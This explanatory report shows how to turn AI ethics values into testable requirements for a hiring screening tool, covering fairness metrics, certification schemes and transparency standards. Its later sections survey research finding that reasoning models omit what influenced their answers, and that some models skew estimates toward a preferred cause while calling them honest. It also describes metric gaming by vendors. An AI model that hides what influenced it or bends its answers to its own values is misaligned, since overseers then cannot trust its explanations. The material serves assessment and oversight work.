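### When a norm can be enforced

Aler Tubella and colleagues take two conditions for an enforceable norm from earlier work by Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues. The norm must be verifiable, meaning that a machine can check it with the time and resources available. It must also be computationally tractable, meaning that the machine can check it at any moment, quickly and with little computation.

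The 30% norm easily meets both conditions, since checking it takes one application and one division. The norm for similar customers requires records of many applicants, and a bank with 100,000 past decisions has about five billion pairs to compare. Sorting the applicants first would greatly reduce the work, but someone has to define similarity before a computer can do the sorting. A norm may also be easy to build into a system but hard to monitor. A bank could train a neural network on its past decisions to treat similar cases alike, and still have no easy way to check that no decision differs too much from those in similar cases.

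A limit that is easy to check may still be a bad one. If a bank can charge at most 1.5 times the central bank's interest rate, the cap is 6% when that rate is 4%, but zero when that rate is zero. A cap of two percentage points above the central bank's rate avoids this problem, but may be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

The two conditions therefore favour simple norms, which may express the value less well. The method also cannot show that a "counts as" statement is right, so a system that stays within the glass box is fair only if the people who drew up the box understood fairness correctly. Aler Tubella and colleagues sketch the method and leave working implementations and a formal language for the requirements to later research.

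### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) offers a fuller framework, called VCIO after its four levels. VDE, a German engineering association, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the group, which included philosophers, engineers and social scientists. A *value* is a general ethical concern. *Criteria* define what fulfils or violates the value. *Indicators*, usually written as questions, show whether a system meets a criterion, and *observables* are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst.

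One indicator for accountability, for example, is whether the institution that operates the system has assigned responsibility for it. The possible answers, from best to worst, are a clearly defined contract, an agreement documented in some other form, a purely oral agreement, and no agreement. An assessor could use this indicator for the screening tool's answerability requirement.

The AI Ethics Impact Group emphasizes that nobody can logically deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. In its example, people may agree that a lake should be managed sustainably and that this means good water quality. But those who drink the water want a low phosphate level, while the fish population does better with a higher one. People can therefore accept the same measurement and disagree about whether it is good. For this reason, the framework calls for fresh discussion at every level, including about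 what to measure.

It also deliberately combines requirements on the system with requirements on the process. The group considers values easier to verify on the system, and warns that relying on process requirements alone encourages "fig leaf behaviour", especially by large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. Yet most of its own indicators for justice concern the process. They cover whether developers analysed the training data for bias, whether anyone outside the company investigates errors, and whether affected groups take part, but none measures the gap in error rates.

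*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) developed the framework into a published specification with answers graded from A to G. One of its fairness indicators is whether metrics for tracking fairness are in place. To earn an A, a vendor must have several metrics that fit its definition of fairness, have developed them with the affected groups, and document them publicly. The screening tool's vendor could meet all these conditions and earn an A even if it found that the tool rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men.

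The specification sets no minimum grades and leaves these to companies, users and governments. Its scoring can also hide a failure on one criterion. Grades A to G correspond to scores of 0 to 6, and the score for a value is the rounded average of the scores for its criteria. Fairness has three criteria, covering fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. A vendor that ignores discrimination during development and gets a G for the first criterion can still get a C for fairness if it gets an A for the other two, because its average score is 2.

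As a partial safeguard, some indicators are "negative anchors", and a G on one of these gives the whole criterion a G. But the rule does not apply to the value as a whole, so the value's average can still hide the failure.

### Adding principles: a robot and a face-swapping system

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) extend the framework to VPCIO by adding principles between values and criteria. In their account, a value is a desirable state and a principle guides action. The difference matters when an action is wrong but does no harm. Suppose a hiring system filters out a woman because of her gender after she has lost interest in the job. She is no worse off, but the system has discriminated against her, and an assessor who looks only for bad consequences would miss it.

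The later framework's three values are well-being, justice and understanding. It reclassifies transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability, which were values in the earlier framework, as principles. This makes the framework tidier and brings it closer to published ethics guidelines, although an assessor still depends on the indicators below.

The paper's main case study is a robot that searches an area for radioactive hazards before emergency workers enter. One indicator is whether the robot's software encourages its operator to make decisions. For the best grade, the software must give the operator all the relevant information, avoid pushing any option, and make options it did not suggest just as easy to choose.

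The more important changes concern thresholds. The 2022 specification treats a negative anchor as failed only at G, but Martin and colleagues argue that a D can already be unacceptable for such a robot, for example if its protection against attacks is only partly defined. They also ask how far up a failure should spread. In a thought experiment, the robot detects only 50% of people of colour but 95% of other people, so it misses people of colour ten times as often. They argue that this failure should carry through to the grade for justice, because people the robot doesn't detect could die.

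Their second case is an AI system that swaps faces in photographs for entertainment. If it works less well when one face belongs to a person of colour and the other to a white person, it fails the same fairness criterion as the robot. Here they say one could argue that the failure should only lower the average, provided users can see the low grade for non-discrimination. They add that such a system could do serious harm if someone used it to fake photographs without consent.

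The two cases are a good argument for setting thresholds by use, but they do not show how to set them. Martin and colleagues assume that another body will decide which indicators are anchors. That body would have to judge, for example, whether the screening tool is more like the robot or the face-swapping system. The robot is clearly the better comparison, since a wrong rejection can keep someone out of a job, but this depends on a judgement about harm that the scoring rules cannot provide.

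### IEEE 7000 and the search for values

IEEE 7000 deals mainly with an earlier problem, finding out what values a system affects. IEEE (2021), the engineers' professional body, describes the standard as a set of processes for considering ethical values while an organisation explores and develops a product. The international version, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), has five processes: exploring how people will use the system, eliciting and ranking values, defining ethical requirements, designing to reduce ethical risks, and managing transparency.

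*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022), co-written by Sarah Spiekermann, vice-chair of the working group that wrote the standard, describes three questions from moral philosophy that the project team and a broad group of stakeholders answer. They ask what values the system would help or harm if many people used it, how it would affect people's character in the long run, and which of the team's own priorities it threatens, counting only those they would want society to keep. There can be many answers; students who examined a telemedicine start-up found 54 ways its platform might harm values and 63 ways it might promote them.

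The team groups these into core values, adds aspects that the law and the philosophical literature recognise, and asks executives and stakeholder representatives to rank the values. It then writes "ethical value requirements". One for privacy might be that users can easily give consent, based on information that is instantly accessible and understandable to laypeople.

This approach can find values that standard lists omit. Spiekermann and Winkler describe students who assessed a system for tracking customers inside a fashion shop aimed at older people. One group read a list of principles and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group did not read the list but visited the shop, talked to customers, and concluded that helpfulness was the most important value. Because only the second group visited the shop, the visit may explain the result better than the absence of a list.

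The standard does not specify which properties the finished system must have. ISO/IEC/IEEE state in its scope that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy. Spiekermann and Winkler say that requirements may include measurable thresholds for later testing and certification, but the innovation team sets them. Two vendors could both follow the standard even if one allowed a two-point gap in error rates and the other a ten-point gap. IEEE 7001, a related standard on transparency, does define levels that an assessor can test.

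Conformity with IEEE 7000 is therefore evidence about the process. It can still help someone who tests the system, because the team has to record its requirements in a "value register". An assessor can test the system against the vendor's own commitments and ask why the vendor chose those thresholds.

### Fairness in numbers: the impact ratio

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the screening tool passes 60 of the men and 36 of the women to a recruiter. The selection rates are 30% and 18%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the *impact ratio*:

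0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60.

The usual threshold for this ratio in US employment practice has long been four-fifths, or 0.80. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a lower ratio generally counted as evidence of adverse impact, so the tool fails with a ratio of 0.60. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools also uses impact ratios.

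The ratio is popular partly because it is easy to calculate. The assessor needs only the tool's decisions and each candidate's group, and nobody has to judge who was qualified.

If the tool's long-run selection rates were equal, a gap this large would occur in only about one sample in 200, so the assessor can be confident that the tool passes women less often. The assessor can be less confident that the long-run ratio is below 0.80, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.86.

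With fewer candidates, a single decision can change the result. If the tool selects 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.67 and the tool fails. Selecting one more woman raises the ratio to 0.83, and the tool passes. The guidelines allow for this by giving less weight to differences based on few candidates and more weight to smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant.

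The impact ratio also does not measure the requirement in the running example, which concerns errors among qualified candidates. If 60 of the men and 36 of the women were qualified, a tool that made no mistakes would also have a ratio of 0.60. Conversely, if 60 men and 100 women were qualified and the tool passed 60 qualified candidates from each group, the ratio would be a perfect 1, even though the tool had rejected 40% of the qualified women and none of the qualified men.

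The ratio is still useful, because a low one is a good reason to ask why the groups fare so differently. In US practice, an employer can respond by showing that the selection procedure is related to the job. But an assessor who reports a good ratio as proof of even error rates has not tested the error rates.

### Why fairness measures conflict

*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why a system usually cannot meet every reasonable measure of fairness at once. Its subject is COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated about 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The developer replied that its high-risk ratings were about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims can be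 true because they use different measures of fairness.

For the screening tool, let *p* be the share of a group's candidates who are qualified, called the base rate. Three other quantities describe how the tool treats the group:

- The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of qualified candidates whom the tool passes.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of unqualified candidates whom it passes.
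- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of passed candidates who are qualified.

Among *N* candidates, the tool passes *N* × *p* × TPR who are qualified and *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR who are not. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of unqualified to qualified candidates among those passed is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

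If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, except in trivial cases such as a tool that passes only qualified people. With PPV and TPR both at 0.8, a group with a base rate of 50% has an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. A group with a base rate of 20% has an FPR of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. With 200 candidates in each group, the counts are:

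| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified candidates | 100 | 40 |
| Qualified and passed | 80 | 32 |
| Unqualified but passed | 20 | 8 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The tool in the running example meets the requirement perfectly, because it rejects 20% of the qualified candidates in each group. Its recommendations are also equally reliable for both groups. But an unqualified candidate from group A is four times as likely to be recommended as one from group B, and the impact ratio is only 0.40.

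The vendor could equalise the false positive rates by passing 24 more unqualified candidates from group B. The PPV for that group would then fall to 50%, and a recruiter who noticed might distrust every recommendation from group B, including the 32 candidates who are qualified. A more accurate tool would reduce the conflict, but as long as the base rates differ, only a perfect one would remove it.

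A similar calculation exposes a problem in the original VCIO table for justice. The best answer on bias in the training data requires demographic parity, equality of odds and equality of opportunity together. Demographic parity means equal selection rates, and equality of odds means equal true and false positive rates. A group's selection rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by

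(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (TPR − FPR).

When the base rates differ, this is zero only if TPR equals FPR, meaning the tool passes qualified and unqualified people equally often. If the top grade were read as a requirement on the tool's decisions, only a useless tool could earn it.

Someone therefore has to choose which measure to equalize. This is an ethical choice, and tests can only show the consequences of each option. Equal true positive rates give qualified candidates the same chance of being recommended, whatever their group. Equal PPV means that recommended candidates are equally likely to be qualified in every group. Equal selection rates may be the best choice for someone who thinks the base rates reflect unequal schooling, or prejudice among the recruiters who judged candidates' qualifications.

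Herzog and Blank, in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles to practice gap*, criticise the demand for clearly actionable ethical rules, which they think can reduce ethics to technical implementation. They support inclusive and philosophically grounded reflection instead. The arithmetic supports their view on choosing a measure. But once people have chosen one, a precise rule lets a rejected candidate or a regulator hold the vendor to that choice. The specification should record which measure they chose, what they rejected and why.

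### How translation fails, and how to notice

An indicator can fail to measure the value it stands for. The clearest sign is that it disagrees with other evidence about the same value. Suppose the screening tool has equal error rates for women and men when past recruiters' ratings determine who was qualified, but the women it passes go on to do much better at work than the men it passes. The tool may be applying a higher standard to women, and using the ratings as the benchmark may hide this. An assessor should also try to think of a system that would score well but still be plainly unacceptable, such as the discriminatory tool that earns an A for having fairness metrics.

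AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, often have this problem. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean et al., 2025) reports on a study in which 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the quality it claims to measure. The reviewers found weaknesses in how benchmark designers defined qualities such as safety and robustness, chose tasks and scored answers. These weaknesses undermined the claims based on the results. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The paper recommends that designers define the quality first, keep unrelated skills out of the test, and justify why the tasks represent that quality.

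An assessor can also check whether a benchmark mainly measures something other than the property it is meant to test. Ren et al. (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general capabilities. On such a benchmark, a higher score may show only that a model is more capable. If a vendor offers such a score as evidence of safety, the assessor should ask whether the model scores higher than others of similar capability.

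A threshold may have no justification, which becomes obvious when nobody can say what gets worse when it is crossed. For example, Hauschke and Hildebrandt grade the renewable share of the electricity used in development at 99%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. These look like round numbers chosen for convenience, which is harmless in a rough scale but a poor basis for refusing a certificate. The American agencies acknowledged that their four-fifths threshold was a rule of thumb for directing attention to serious discrepancies.

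An assessor can test the choice of threshold by moving it a little. If a limit of four points instead of three would change the verdict on half the tools on the market, the choice needs a strong argument, such as an estimate of how many candidates each extra point would harm. The assessor should also ask who chose the number, because a vendor that sets its own limit after seeing its results can always pass.

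An indicator can also become a target. The vendor of the tool with an impact ratio of 0.60 could pass 12 more women, chosen at random from the 164 whom the tool rejected. The selection rate for women would rise to 24% and the ratio to exactly 0.80. If 30 of the rejected women were qualified, the random choice would pass only about two of them. A sign of this practice is that the targeted number improves while related measures, such as the true positive rate for women, hardly change.

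Repeated attempts can have the same effect without any change to the tool. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but if 27 equally good versions each receive a score with some random error, the best score will on average be about two standard errors too high. An assessor of the screening tool should therefore ask how many versions the vendor tested, and retest the chosen one on applications that the vendor has never seen.

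## Checking transparency

A vendor can look transparent without telling anyone much. The screening tool's vendor could publish a fifty-page description, show every candidate a notice, and still be unable to find out why the tool rejected a particular person months earlier. It could also send rejected candidates explanations that have nothing to do with how the tool scored them.

An assessor has three separate things to check. *Disclosure* means that documents and notices exist, and that people can find and understand them. *Traceability* means that an investigator can reconstruct a particular event from the records. *Explanation* means that the reasons people receive are the real reasons for what the system did. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, note that the European Commission's expert group on AI divided transparency similarly, into communication, traceability and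 explainability.

| | A check on the screening tool | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Do candidates see and understand the notice? | What happened to any one application |
| Traceability | Can an investigator repeat a past decision from the records? | Why the tool gave that score |
| Explanation | Does the score change when the stated reason no longer applies? | Whether the reason was a fair one |

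### How IEEE 7001 makes transparency testable

Winfield and colleagues describe the draft of IEEE 7001, a transparency standard for autonomous systems such as robots, chatbots and loan software. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) report in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* that the standard has since been ratified.

Winfield and colleagues argue that transparency can be measured, even though it is not a single physical quantity like energy consumption, because its effects differ in ways people can observe. After an accident, for example, an investigator may be able to draw up a detailed timeline or may discover nothing at all. The standard therefore defines levels from 0 (none) to 5 (the most achievable), and each level requires a feature that is demonstrably present or not. This makes transparency testable, but the levels are only a ranking, so level 4 does not mean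 twice as much transparency as level 2.

Different people need different information, so the standard has a separate scale for each of five groups. The examples below come from the draft's requirements for robots and from its worked cases.

| Group | Lower levels | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| End users | 1: a manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances; 2: an interactive version of it | 3: a "why did you just do that?" function; 4: a "what would you do if …?" function |
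| General public and bystanders | 1: the system identifies itself as a machine | 2: it shows where its sensors are, and public information explains what data it stores |
| Safety certifiers | A technical specification and evidence of how the designer tested the system | 3: a simulation of the system; higher levels may need source code and everything required to repeat the tests |
| Accident investigators | 1: a recording of the robot's surroundings; 2: a time-stamped log of inputs, commands and outputs | 3: a log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions; 4: the reasons for them; 5: tools for visualising the log |
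| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 1: certified quality management; 2: an ethical risk assessment | 3: procedures for ethical governance; 4: complete audit trails of all these |

Most of the features for the first four groups are system properties or documents about the system. The features for lawyers are almost entirely evidence about the company, so a high level for that group shows little about how the system behaves.

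The five groups also fit the screening tool awkwardly. Its users are recruiters, while candidates, who have the most to lose, seem to belong with the general public. The levels Winfield and colleagues describe for the public cover the machine's identity and the data it collects but not the reasons for its decisions. An assessor who wants candidates to receive reasons would have to apply the users' scale to candidates too.

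Another weakness is that an assessor who checks only whether a "why did you just do that?" function is present could pass one that invents its answers, even though the standard defines transparency as the transfer of *honest* information. This weakness has grown since 2021, when most robots could not support such a function, because a language model can now produce a fluent answer to that question about almost anything.

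### Specifying transparency and assessing it

The standard has two uses. A *System Transparency Specification* sets out, before or during design, which levels a system should reach for each group. A *System Transparency Assessment* examines an existing system and records which levels it has reached and the evidence for them.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the specification with an imaginary company that plans a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company requires level 3 for accident investigators, so the robot must log its high-level decisions. It does not require the "why" and "what if" functions for users, because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. If a company writes down why a higher level is unnecessary, critics can dispute its specific reasons.

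As an example, they assess RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear with a chatbot, an internet connection and cameras for eyes. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found that a child might come to believe the bear cares for them, and that the bear kept no log for investigating accidents. For the transparency assessment, they assume that the designers have since added a log.

| Group | Levels reached | Evidence |
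|---|---|---|
| End users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents that covers the risks, and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it starts or wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy-safety certificate, with descriptions of the system and how the designers validated it |
| Accident investigators | 2 | The new data log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | The ethical risk assessment, available on request |

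The result is a profile rather than a single score. The profile matters because a system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, and Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare statement of compliance would mislead. The level a system should reach depends on the harm it could do, which the company has to judge in an ethical risk assessment.

A presence test can confirm that the bear announces it is a robot, but finding out whether the announcement works would require asking the children. A three-year-old may hear every morning that the bear is a robot and still believe that it loves them.

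### What AI companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. For the third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

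Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, using an AI agent to find material they had missed and checking its findings by hand. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

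The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about their training data. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data.

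The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. In some respects it clearly has. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. But the 17-point fall is a poor measure of the deterioration, because the researchers changed the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the revised ones were stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model can do, whereas in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. The set of companies also changed, and half as many submitted reports. Comparing the same companies on the nine unchanged indicators would be fairer, though nine is a small number.

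The index scores what companies disclose, which can differ greatly from how their systems behave. A company earns a point for publishing the results of its risk tests even if they are alarming. On some indicators, it can also earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that an outsider can learn a lot about its model, but an employer still would not know whether a screening tool built on it treats women fairly.

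### Testing the duties in Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires some kinds of disclosure. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. An outsider can test much of this through the interface, without seeing code or documents.

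Suppose the vendor adds a chatbot that answers candidates' questions. It must tell candidates clearly, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are talking to an AI. The assessor can open the chatbot as a candidate would, on each device and in each language, and record whether the notice appears in time. The assessor should also test with a screen reader, because a blind candidate would miss a notice that exists only as an image. If the vendor argues that no notice is necessary because the chatbot is obviously an AI, the assessor can have a hundred people chat without one and ask what they were talking to. If thirty say it was a recruiter, then it was not obvious that they were talking to an AI.

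The chatbot's replies vary more than the page around it, so the assessor needs to test them repeatedly. The assessor can ask whether there is a person on the other end, using many wordings, early and late in the conversation, and after telling the chatbot to play a recruiter called Anna. Late questions matter because a chatbot that claims to be human undoes even a faultless notice at the start. If *n* trials produce no false answer, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Three hundred conversations without a false answer therefore support a claim that the failure rate is less than 1% for questions like the ones asked.

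If a system marks the content it generates, the assessor should report two rates together for the detector. The *detection rate* is the share of marked items that the detector finds, and the assessor can measure it on content generated with the system. The *false positive rate* is the share of unmarked items that the detector wrongly reports as marked, and the assessor can measure it on material from before such systems existed. The assessor should also measure the detection rate after ordinary changes to the content, such as cropping a picture, compressing it or taking a screenshot.

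Even a low false positive rate can cause many false accusations. Suppose the detector flags 80% of a system's images after ordinary editing and wrongly flags 1% of other images. If a newspaper receives 10,000 images, 100 of them from the system, the detector correctly flags 80 of those and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900. More than half the images it flags did not come from the system.

Text is harder to mark because a short passage has little room for a signal. In one common method, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal halves at every step, and the model favours one half. Unmarked text contains favoured words about half the time. In 200 words a detector would expect about 100, with a standard deviation of

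√(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7.

If a detector finds that 130 of a text's 200 words are ones the watermark favours, the text is probably marked. About half the words in an unmarked text would be favoured, and fewer than one such text in 50,000 would contain 130 or more by chance. But in a 40-word passage, the same proportion is only 26 words, and about one unmarked passage in 25 would contain at least that many. An assessor should therefore report the detector's error rates for different lengths of text.

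Article 50 requires marking to be effective and reliable as far as technically feasible, but sets no minimum detection rate, so someone still has to choose one. A missing mark does not show that a person made the content, since it may have come from a system that does not mark its output.

### Reconstructing a decision

An assessor can test traceability by planting events and checking whether someone else can recover them. One member of the team submits 60 applications to the screening tool over several weeks and keeps a private record of each. Later, a colleague who has seen only the vendor's logs tries to establish what each application contained, which version of the tool scored it, what cut-off applied and whether a recruiter overruled the result. The colleague then runs each application through the archived version to check whether it gets the same score.

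Reconstructing planted cases from the log is a better test than inspecting its format, because a log can have every required field and still lack information needed for the reconstruction. A common problem is that the vendor rents a model from another company, which may replace it without keeping the old version available. By the same 3/*n* rule, 60 successful reconstructions out of 60 would still be compatible with a failure rate of 5%. The planted cases should therefore include difficult ones, such as an application submitted during an update.

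Level 4 of the investigators' scale also requires the log to include the reasons for decisions. In a conventional program, the reason can be the rule that applied. If the tool uses a large neural network, the reason in the log is usually another piece of generated text, and somebody has to check whether it is true.

### Testing whether an explanation is true

Nobody can reliably read the reasons for a decision directly from a large neural network, so researchers test explanations by changing the input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as *faithful* if it mentions a change that altered the decision and omits one that didn't.

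Suppose the screening tool rejects a candidate and its explanation is that she has never managed staff. The assessor can add two years of management experience to the CV and run it again. If the tool still rejects her and her score hardly changes, the stated reason probably had little effect on the decision. The assessor can then restore the CV and change something not mentioned in the explanation, such as her name or university. If this reverses the decision and the new explanation still doesn't mention it, the explanation has omitted a factor that affected the decision.

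Language models often give different answers to the same input, so each version of an input needs to be run many times. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran each version 30 times. In one of their cases, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 runs it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled the model. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", which does not affect what the code does, the error appeared in one run of 30. A full investigation of this kind cost roughly one or two dollars.

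At present, rerunning the system is a more dependable check than looking inside the model, even for an assessor with full access. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that interpret a model's internal activity and asked it to predict whether particular changes to the input would alter the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions beyond what it achieved by reading the transcript alone.

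### Do reasoning models state what influenced them?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The chain of thought looks like an explanation of the answer, and companies and researchers hope to use it to monitor AI systems. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested whether it mentions what influenced the answer.

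They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept only the cases where the model switched to the cued answer. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought described the cue's influence. Merely repeating the cue did not count. The table gives the share of switched answers for which the chain of thought described that influence.

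| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option, as beside the right answers in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
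| The user asks "Are you sure?" | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

The reasoning models did much better than the others, but still did not mention the professor in about a third to a half of the cases where their answer changed when the cue was added. In a few of these cases, the cue may not have caused the change, because models switched answers 1–5% of the time without any cue. Training may explain some of the rest. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o grade responses as a reward model would in training, it preferred those that left out the cue.

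Other researchers got different rates for the same model. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues (2025), using six kinds of hint, found acknowledgement rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using the same kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. But the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points depending on which of three methods Young used to classify the same 10,276 cases. A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the assessor also states which hints they used and how they classified the responses.

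Which text the assessor reads also matters. In Young's experiments, about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained keywords acknowledging the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Keywords are a crude measure, and answers may contain fewer of them partly because they are shorter, but most people see only the answer.

Testing only the answers would not reveal such differences. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on 1,500 questions each, with biasing material added. The material turned a right answer wrong in 1.3% of cases for GPT-4o and 1.2% for Claude, but GPT-4o's reasoning acknowledged the material in 13% of all cases and Claude's in 75%. The comparison is much weaker for the cases that matter most, where the material turned a right answer wrong, because there were only 19 of these for GPT-4o and 18 for Claude.

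### Influences that planted hints miss

Newer models often ignore planted hints, so a good result on the older tests may show only that the hint had no effect. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) instead tested for influence from the models' own values. It asked models to estimate odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below, or the other way round. The threshold was the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model's estimates would send money to the good cause half the time.

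If a share *b* of the answers is biased and always lands on the good side, and the rest land there half the time, the total on the good side is

*b* + (1 − *b*)/2.

A model that lands there 90% of the time therefore has a *b* of 0.8. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored roughly this, while GPT-5.6 scored 0.16. In their reasoning, Gemini often wrote that it was adjusting the estimate to help the good cause, and Claude often described the estimate as honest while revising it until it crossed the threshold. Betley and colleagues warn against using their tests to rank models, partly because they developed most of them on Claude. A model may also score well because it has a weaker preference about the outcome, rather than because it keeps its values out of its answers.

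The method is useful for the screening tool because it can detect an influence across many decisions even when no single decision proves it. Betley and colleagues also mention earlier research by Karvonen and Marks in which language models in realistic hiring tests favoured female and Black candidates without mentioning this in their reasoning. An assessor who read only the reasoning would have missed this preference.

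Some companies show outsiders only a summary of the chain of thought, which an assessor may mistake for the original. Betley and colleagues compared the two for Claude Opus 4.8 and found acknowledgments of the bet's influence more often in the summaries than in the original text. An assessor who tests summaries may therefore overestimate how faithful the original is.

How information reaches a model also affects whether its reasoning discloses that information's influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, such as an email search. For every model, the reasoning was less likely to record a decision to follow the preference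 when the text came from the tool. It was also less likely to do so when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes rather than read a plain summary.

A screening tool that searches a recruiter's emails could pick up a preference for younger candidates in this way. If the assessor plants cues only in the main prompt, the results will probably look too good. Instructing the model to name its sources does not reliably fix this. Gema and colleagues found that the instruction narrowed the gap between the two routes for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less open about cues in the user's message.

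A model's explanation can also cite a factor that hardly affected its decision. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had four models decide whether to inspect a safety report before putting a system into use. In their explanations, the models mostly weighed probabilities against costs. But raising the stated probability of a problem from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points, while raising the severity from negligible to high increased one model's rate (o3) from 15% to 89%. In further tests on close decisions, how the evidence was presented could change the choice, but the explanations mostly didn't mention it. Because the explanations seemed sensible, Tafveez could detect these discrepancies only by changing one factor at a time.

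### A transparent system can still do wrong

The main objection to this effort is that transparency does not improve a system. The screening tool could notify every candidate that a machine will score them, log each decision completely, and accurately report to a woman that it lowered her score because she is a woman. It would pass the checks for disclosure, traceability and explanation while still discriminating against women.

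This is correct, so a transparency result cannot replace a test of error rates. The usual reply is that transparency serves accountability, which Winfield and colleagues consider impossible without it. The woman who receives the true explanation can take it to a lawyer or a regulator. If the tool instead tells her, falsely, that she lacks experience managing staff, she may spend two years gaining it and then be rejected again. The giraffe estimates show the same difference on a small scale. A reader can discard the number if the reasoning shows that the model chose it to help a good cause, but has less reason to if the reasoning instead repeats assurances of honesty.

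The reply holds only if the information reaches someone who can act on it. Betley and colleagues found that the models' final answers mostly left out the bias, so a user who read only those answers would probably not have learned about it. A candidate with a true explanation also needs someone at the vendor with the authority to correct the decision, which is the answerability requirement and not a property of the tool.

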